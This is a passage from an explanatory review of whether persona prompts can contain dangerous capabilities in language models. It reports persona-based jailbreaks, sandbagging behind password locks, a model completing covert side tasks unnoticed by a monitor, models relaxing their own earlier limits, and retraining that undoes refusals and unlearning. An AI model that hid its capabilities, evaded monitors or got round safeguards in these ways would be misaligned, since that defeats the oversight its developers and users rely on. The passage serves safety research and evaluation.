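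Finally they turned the direct prompt's last state to point along $d$, without changing its length, and let the model continue.

Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it reasoned in writing. Qwen's rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% in writing. But averaging the directions for all of a task's questions and using that average for every question left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower.

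This last result contrasts with the resets by Tan and colleagues, in which one shift, the same for every question, restored most of the right answers in models told to fail. Those models could evidently do the rest themselves. A shared shift did not help in Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment, so the direct runs apparently lacked something specific to each question. But the two interventions differ in other ways. Mehrafarin and Konstas changed the whole state at one position in a late layer, which leaves the model few layers in which to use a shared shift.

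The high scores overstate how much information the directions contain. The researchers chose the states by checking the resulting answers against the answer key, and on a yes-or-no question many states would pass that check by luck. This selection may also partly explain why the directions scored higher than the reasoning they came from.

The directions also did not always produce a finished answer. On GSM8K, Llama wrote about 39 tokens of short steps after the change, compared with 179 in its normal reasoning. The change seems to have started Llama on the right calculation, which it still had to write out.

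Written reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can also contain useful states. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026), an earlier study of GSM8K, found at least one state that led a direct run to the right answer for all but six of the problems the model had got wrong. Such states were less common than in successful reasoning, and the researchers could try every layer and position when looking for them. Still, the right answer may form along the way even when a character writes flawed steps.

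### Work left undone, or done before speaking

A model that doesn't start the work while playing a character still has the capability, since Opus writes good code as soon as the librarian is gone. It is less clear that a further instruction would get a model to do the work while it is still playing the character. Every request in the librarian study asked for a complete block of code, but Opus often didn't write one. The model in the noise replication was told to reason step by step and often didn't.

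A model can choose to skip a task without first working out the answer. It only has to recognise that it faces a maths problem or a programming task and that the character wouldn't do it. To play a child who solves the easy problems and gives up on the hard ones, it would also need some idea of how hard each problem is, which it might get from the problem's length or wording without solving it.

A stronger objection is that many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, so they can solve the whole problem and only then speak as the novice. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 was prompted to reason as a confident seventh-grader making one plausible mistake, and was given the wrong answer to reach. On a problem about plastic spoons, the model reached the right answer, 10, in its reasoning and then added a step to force the pupil's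 answer, 4.

The model clearly used its capability in that example, and the right answer appears in the text, so no probe is needed to find it. But the task encouraged this by requiring the model to work towards a given wrong answer, and the example doesn't show how often the same thing happens when the prompt only describes a weak pupil. The forum replication points the other way because its model mostly skipped the reasoning, but that model was tiny and hadn't been specially trained to reason before answering.

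Researchers could measure this by giving reasoning models long problems to answer as a weak character and counting how often the right result appears in the reasoning before the character's reply. No published study seems to have done this. Finding the right result there would show that the model worked out the answer, but its absence would be good evidence of an unused capability only if the model can't solve the problem in a single pass.

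## Whether a limited character can contain a dangerous capability

Some model capabilities are dangerous in the wrong hands, such as finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Since models often do worse when they play weak characters, a developer might hope to contain such a capability by having the model always play someone who lacks it. For instance, the developer of a general assistant could start every conversation with a persona prompt describing a librarian who has never programmed. The developer would expect the librarian to answer questions about history or grammar but be unable to help anyone attack a computer.

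Nobody who proposes this needs to believe that the prompt removes anything from the weights. The hope is only that the capability has no effect while the character is in place. The argument runs as follows:

1. The character lacks the capability.
2. The model produces only what the character could produce.
3. It does so for every input and for as long as a conversation lasts.
4. The capability doesn't shape the character's choices in ways that nobody sees.
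5. So while the character is in place, the capability can't do any harm.

The premise about unseen influence is necessary. Suppose a user asks the librarian which of three programs to install. A librarian who can't program could recommend any of them, so no recommendation would break character. But the model may still use its knowledge of the programs' flaws to choose one.

The proposal also depends on the persona prompt always being there. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add the prompt to every request, but anyone who downloads the weights writes the whole input and can leave the prompt out. The proposal therefore can't work for open-weight models.

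### Deciding what the character can't do

The developer invented the librarian, so she lacks the capability by definition. Deciding exactly what she should be unable to do is harder, because harmful and useful skills overlap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a narrow distinction of this kind. Fable, the version for general use, is allowed to look for security flaws in source code, because a program's defenders usually have its source. Anthropic blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers use that technique more often than defenders do.

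It's hard to imagine a believable person with exactly this gap in their skills. The developer could make the character ignorant of all software, but would then lose a lot of harmless help. With a narrower description, the model has to guess where the boundary lies in cases the description doesn't mention. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that even careful boundaries usually leave grey areas that people can exploit, because the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends.

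### Replies that the character couldn't give

A lot of evidence contradicts the premise that a model produces only what its character could. Simulated fifth-graders read too well, the librarian Linnea usually wrote code that largely worked, and even some models that kept Zhang's secrets leaked them when the prompt's format changed.

A model may also take on a character while keeping its usual one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models professional roles such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. The models typically took on the role but still described themselves as AI systems. When Qwen 3 32B played an economist and a user asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. These questions were about identity rather than knowledge, but a model that plays a librarian in this way would probably still use its knowledge of programming.

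Containment also requires much more reliability than most other uses of a character. If a simulated pupil occasionally knows too much, a practice lesson for a new teacher is slightly less realistic. If the librarian occasionally explains how to attack a computer, the containment has failed. Suppose she does so with probability $p$ on each relevant request, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ requests is

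$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 requests is 63%. An experiment that tested such a character with a few hundred prompts could easily find no failures.

### How long a character lasts

The third premise is that the character holds across all inputs and over long conversations. Lu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how characters change during a conversation, but they mostly studied the model's default character, the helpful Assistant that developers train it to be.

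They first needed a way to measure how close a model is to that default. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five different prompts per role. They averaged the internal states over the replies in each role and did the same for the model's ordinary replies. The Assistant Axis is the difference

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}},$$

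where the second term is the average over all the roles that the model fully adopted. A state's position along $v$ indicates how Assistant-like the model is at that moment.

The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four topics. The states stayed within the Assistant's normal range in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three models, even though the simulated users weren't trying to cause it.

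Drift was less gradual than the word suggests. The content of a user's message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The position therefore seems to depend mainly on the user's latest message, which a developer who assigns a character can't control.

Training reinforces the Assistant, so it should be more stable than a character that exists only in a prompt. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that characters described in system prompts weaken considerably within a few turns, as the model pays less attention to the prompt. In one example from their own study, they told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice. As ordinary requests for explanations followed, the model's states returned to the Assistant's range.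 It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

In that conversation, losing the character made the model safer, because the broker was worse than the Assistant. If the model dropped the librarian for the Assistant in the same way, it would help with programming again, but it would also regain the Assistant's trained refusals. Those refusals would be the only protection left, so a developer who had relied on the librarian instead of training the model to refuse would have no protection.

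Playing a weak character might even make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role on the first turn and a harmful request on the second. Replies were very rarely harmful when the first turn left the model near the Assistant end, and tended to be harmful more often the further the model was from it (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). In two of the three models, the fool was among the roles least similar to the Assistant. Distance isn't the only factor, since angel and demon were about equally far away but the demon gave more harmful replies. A developer would need to check that the librarian refuses as reliably as the Assistant.

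It is possible to hold a character in place by force. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which changes the state at several layers according to

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

The formula raises the position $h \cdot v$ to a threshold $\tau$ if it is lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. On prompts meant to bring out harmful characters, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with almost no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. But this method keeps the model in the Assistant character. Even if a developer could find a similar direction for a librarian, keeping the model at that position might preserve her manner but not her ignorance.

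Larger, newer models can have this problem too. Policy experts who read test conversations with Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. This was uncommon and involved the model's own judgements about safety rather than an assigned character, but it is the same kind of failure that the premise rules out.

### Choices that look innocent

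A character can stay within its limits in what it says and still act on knowledge it shouldn't have. Some of Zhang's characters did this when they chose where to search, and such a choice doesn't look suspicious by itself. Prompting a model to play a character seems to leave the knowledge available, as it did in the models that played Darwin and in the chess model that played beginners.

How much this premise matters depends on what the developer fears. Someone who wants to misuse the model usually needs explicit instructions, so a slightly better recommendation from a librarian character would be of little use to them. Hidden influence matters much more if the developer fears that the model itself might act against the developer's wishes. A model working on a company's computers makes thousands of small choices, and the persona prompt would limit only what the character appears to know.

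Reading the output may not reveal such influence. Anthropic tests whether its models can complete a side task while another model monitors them. In one test, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task unnoticed 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. The test measures the model's ability to avoid notice, not its tendency to do so. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's internal use found no sandbagging and no long-running deception. Still, a lack of visible leaks wouldn't establish that the model's hidden knowledge had no effect on a character's choices.

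### What a character can still do

None of the premises about the model's behaviour is secure, so the argument doesn't show that the capability can do no harm. But a persona prompt can still be worth using as a safeguard, even if it sometimes fails. A developer can write one in an afternoon, test it the next day, and withdraw it if it causes trouble, all without training the model or removing the capability for other users.

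A character can also make a model less likely to use a capability that nobody asked for. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote no code as Linnea even when the user asked for it. Someone who chats with a librarian about local history is even less likely to receive a program. This may be enough for a company that only wants its library assistant to stick to library matters.

Anthropic's tests show how much instructions in the input can reduce unsafe replies, although the instructions were about safety and didn't set up a weak character. The company tested the same model on single harmful requests, with no system prompt and then with the near-final prompt for its consumer website. With the prompt, the share of replies that didn't help with the harm rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, so unsafe replies became about 11 times rarer. The model also declined 0.34% of harmless requests, up from none. In longer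 test conversations about child safety, the share that the model handled appropriately throughout rose from 84% to 100%.

Text alone produced large gains, but they came on top of the model's safety training and reflect the mix of requests Anthropic chose. An average over a fixed set of requests doesn't show what happens when someone keeps looking for a request that works.

How much a character adds to other safeguards depends on whether it fails in the same cases as they do. Suppose, hypothetically, that the librarian prompt fails on 10% of dangerous requests and a separate filter misses 1%. If the failures are independent, only 0.1% get past both. If the librarian also fails on every request the filter misses, the figure stays at 1% and the character adds nothing. A character is therefore most useful alongside a safeguard that works differently, such as a separate program that checks requests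 before the model answers them.

### One model, two names

In September 2026, Anthropic released a model in two versions, using safeguards rather than a character to restrict access to its capabilities. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Fable is open to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos is limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

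Fable's protection against cyberattacks has several steps:

1. A probe reads the model's internal states during all use and flags anything related to cybersecurity.
2. A second language model, trained as a classifier, examines the flagged conversations, and its judgement and the probe's together determine whether to block them.
3. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers in Fable's place.

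The last step resembles the proposal about characters, except that Opus 4.8 itself answers, and it can't leak a skill that its weights lack. If Anthropic had instead told the new model to answer as if it were Opus 4.8, the new model's skill could have leaked into the replies. The actual arrangement can still fail when the probe or the classifier doesn't recognise a request.

Anthropic describes getting around these safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". An outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no general method and never got a complete working attack from Fable alone, but in four sessions it got one with the help of a second, less capable model. Fable also still blocks some harmless security work, though less than the previous version did.

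Removing the skill from the weights would have denied it to defenders too. Anthropic instead uses Mythos in a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. The product is available to all customers on the Enterprise plan, so people who can't use Mythos directly can still benefit from its skill in a restricted form.

### What a score in character shows

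The release also shows why a tester must specify what a score measures. Anthropic reports that Fable scores nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the safeguards send almost all such tasks to that model. With the safeguards off, Fable's weights produced a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts on an outdated version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, which ran without some of the browser's usual protections. Fable's score is a fair measure of what a member of the public can get from the service, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of what the weights can do.

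A low score in character has the same limitation. The odds that a model has a capability after it scores low are

$$\frac{P(\text{capable} \mid \text{low})}{P(\text{not capable} \mid \text{low})} = \frac{P(\text{low} \mid \text{capable})}{P(\text{low} \mid \text{not capable})} \times \frac{P(\text{capable})}{P(\text{not capable})}.$$

Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and suppose a model without it always scores low. If the character is convincing, a capable model might also score low 95% of the time, so a low score would reduce the tester's estimate only to 49%. If the tester instead removes the character and tries hard to bring out the model's best performance, a capable model might score low only 5% of the time, and a low score would reduce the estimate to about 5%.

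The better a character keeps a model from using a dangerous capability, the less we can learn from a low score in character about whether the capability is in the weights. If a company reported that its model failed a weapons test while playing a librarian, that would be almost no evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

For this reason, Anthropic reports its cybersecurity results with the safeguards off. For some biology tests it also uses a "helpful-only" version, with its harmlessness training removed, because the normal model would refuse and score too low. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small share of the tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this affects its conclusions, but it means removing the known safeguards doesn't guarantee a full measurement.

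### What it takes to bring the capability back

One way to compare safeguards is by what someone would have to change to make the model show the capability again. A persona prompt is weak by this measure, because a different input is enough.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | What brings the capability back |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | Input | A different input |
| Withholding information | Input | The missing information, from any source |
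| Trained refusal | Weights, mainly the willingness to help | An input that the training didn't cover, or a little further training |
| Unlearning | Weights, including how they represent a topic | Usually a little further training |
| Filtering the training data | What the weights learn in the first place | Long training on the topic, or supplying the knowledge in the input |

Withholding information also changes only the input, but it is more secure than a persona prompt, as Zhang's filter showed. However, most dangerous capabilities consist largely of knowledge in the weights, which such a filter can't remove.

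Trained refusal holds up much better than a character does when the subject or wording changes, but some inputs can still defeat it. The three models Lu and colleagues tested gave harmful replies to between 0.5% and 4.5% of plain harmful questions, and to between 65% and 89% when the prompt also assigned a character likely to comply. These are mid-sized open-weight models, and the prompts came from a collection designed to produce such replies. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to use characters for safety, because assigning a character can also remove a restriction.

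Further training can also undo refusals and other safeguards that developers add after the main training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this consistently takes no more than a few hundred training steps. They quote earlier work that describes the effect of safeguard training as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. Trained locks fit this description, since Tan and colleagues undid many of them with a reset at a single layer.

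### Retraining as a test of removal

Unlearning is supposed to remove a capability, not just make the model refuse to use it, and researchers usually test this by retraining the model. If the capability returns, the retraining may have either uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights or taught that knowledge again. Researchers have several ways to tell which happened.

One way to test whether a model still has knowledge it appears to have lost is to retrain it on material that doesn't contain that knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that, after a common unlearning method was applied to a model, training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. Ten unrelated examples can't have taught those capabilities, so they must still have been in the weights. The survey describes the method as obscuring knowledge more than removing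 it, much like ordinary safety training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that such failures depend more on the sentence structure of the new material than on its subject.

Another way is to divide the knowledge in two. Suppose a developer has tried to make a model forget the symbols of the chemical elements. A researcher can retrain the model on half of the symbols and test it on the other half. Learning that Na stands for sodium doesn't teach anyone that K stands for potassium, so if the model now gets potassium right, it had probably never lost that knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that leading unlearning methods had recovery rates above 88% in rigorous tests. The paper proposes a new method that left accuracy on cybersecurity questions noticeably lower after this kind of retraining, so better unlearning may be possible.

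The amount of retraining needed to restore performance is also informative. Taylor and colleagues gave a team of auditors five models, two of which secretly underperformed unless the input contained a password. The auditors studied the outputs, tried different prompts and read internal states, but judged only one of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task, however, brought both underperforming models back to full performance. This suggests they already had the knowledge, because one example can show a model how to respond to a test but can't teach it the subject.

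Training on one example also sometimes improved the honest models, perhaps because it showed them what kind of answer the test required. A rise in score therefore shows that the weights held more capability than the first score reflected, but not that the model had been hiding it. Even with training allowed, the auditors judged only two of the five models correctly. Demonstrations of other tasks, on which the models hadn't underperformed, didn't work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that a model arrives at for its own reasons. They advise developers to train on the test task before measuring dangerous capabilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

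### Never learning it

A model's ignorance of a subject is most durable when the model was never taught it. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents on dangerous biology from the training text. A simple filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, about 8 to 9% of the total. In the milder version, a classifier examined the flagged documents during the last stage of training and restored many of them. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

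The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, which are fairly harmless in themselves and serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for guessing, so a model could appear to have dangerous knowledge without knowing any biology. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no loss.

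The researchers then retrained the models on more than 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards from later training. Circuit breaking, which had withstood every single-layer reset in Tan and colleagues' experiments, quickly lost its effect even when the retraining text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same text didn't raise the filtered models' scores. The studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast fits the idea that circuit breaking blocks access to knowledge still in the weights, while filtering leaves little to recover.

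The filtered models' ignorance isn't permanent either. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot of training. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good material, since the question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also small and not very capable. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text.

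They also added documents full of incorrect biology to the training data, to replace the missing knowledge with false beliefs. A developer would do roughly the same to train a character who is sincerely wrong, like Darwin about the aether. The false documents gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect they made the models more familiar with the subject, which may have helped the models guess.

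A filtered model can still use the missing facts if someone puts them in the input, a weakness that a persona prompt doesn't share in the same form. Circuit breaking made this harder, and the two methods together resisted most attacks better than either did alone. But no combination held up when attackers both retrained the model and supplied the missing facts.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company which runs its own model could use this weakness to its advantage. It could train the model on filtered data and keep the sensitive knowledge in a separate database, which the model can access only when serving trusted users. For everyone else, the model would be much like the librarian in the proposal, except that it would actually lack the knowledge instead of pretending to. However, facts are easier to keep in a database than skills, and it is unclear how much of a skill like programming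 a developer could separate this way.
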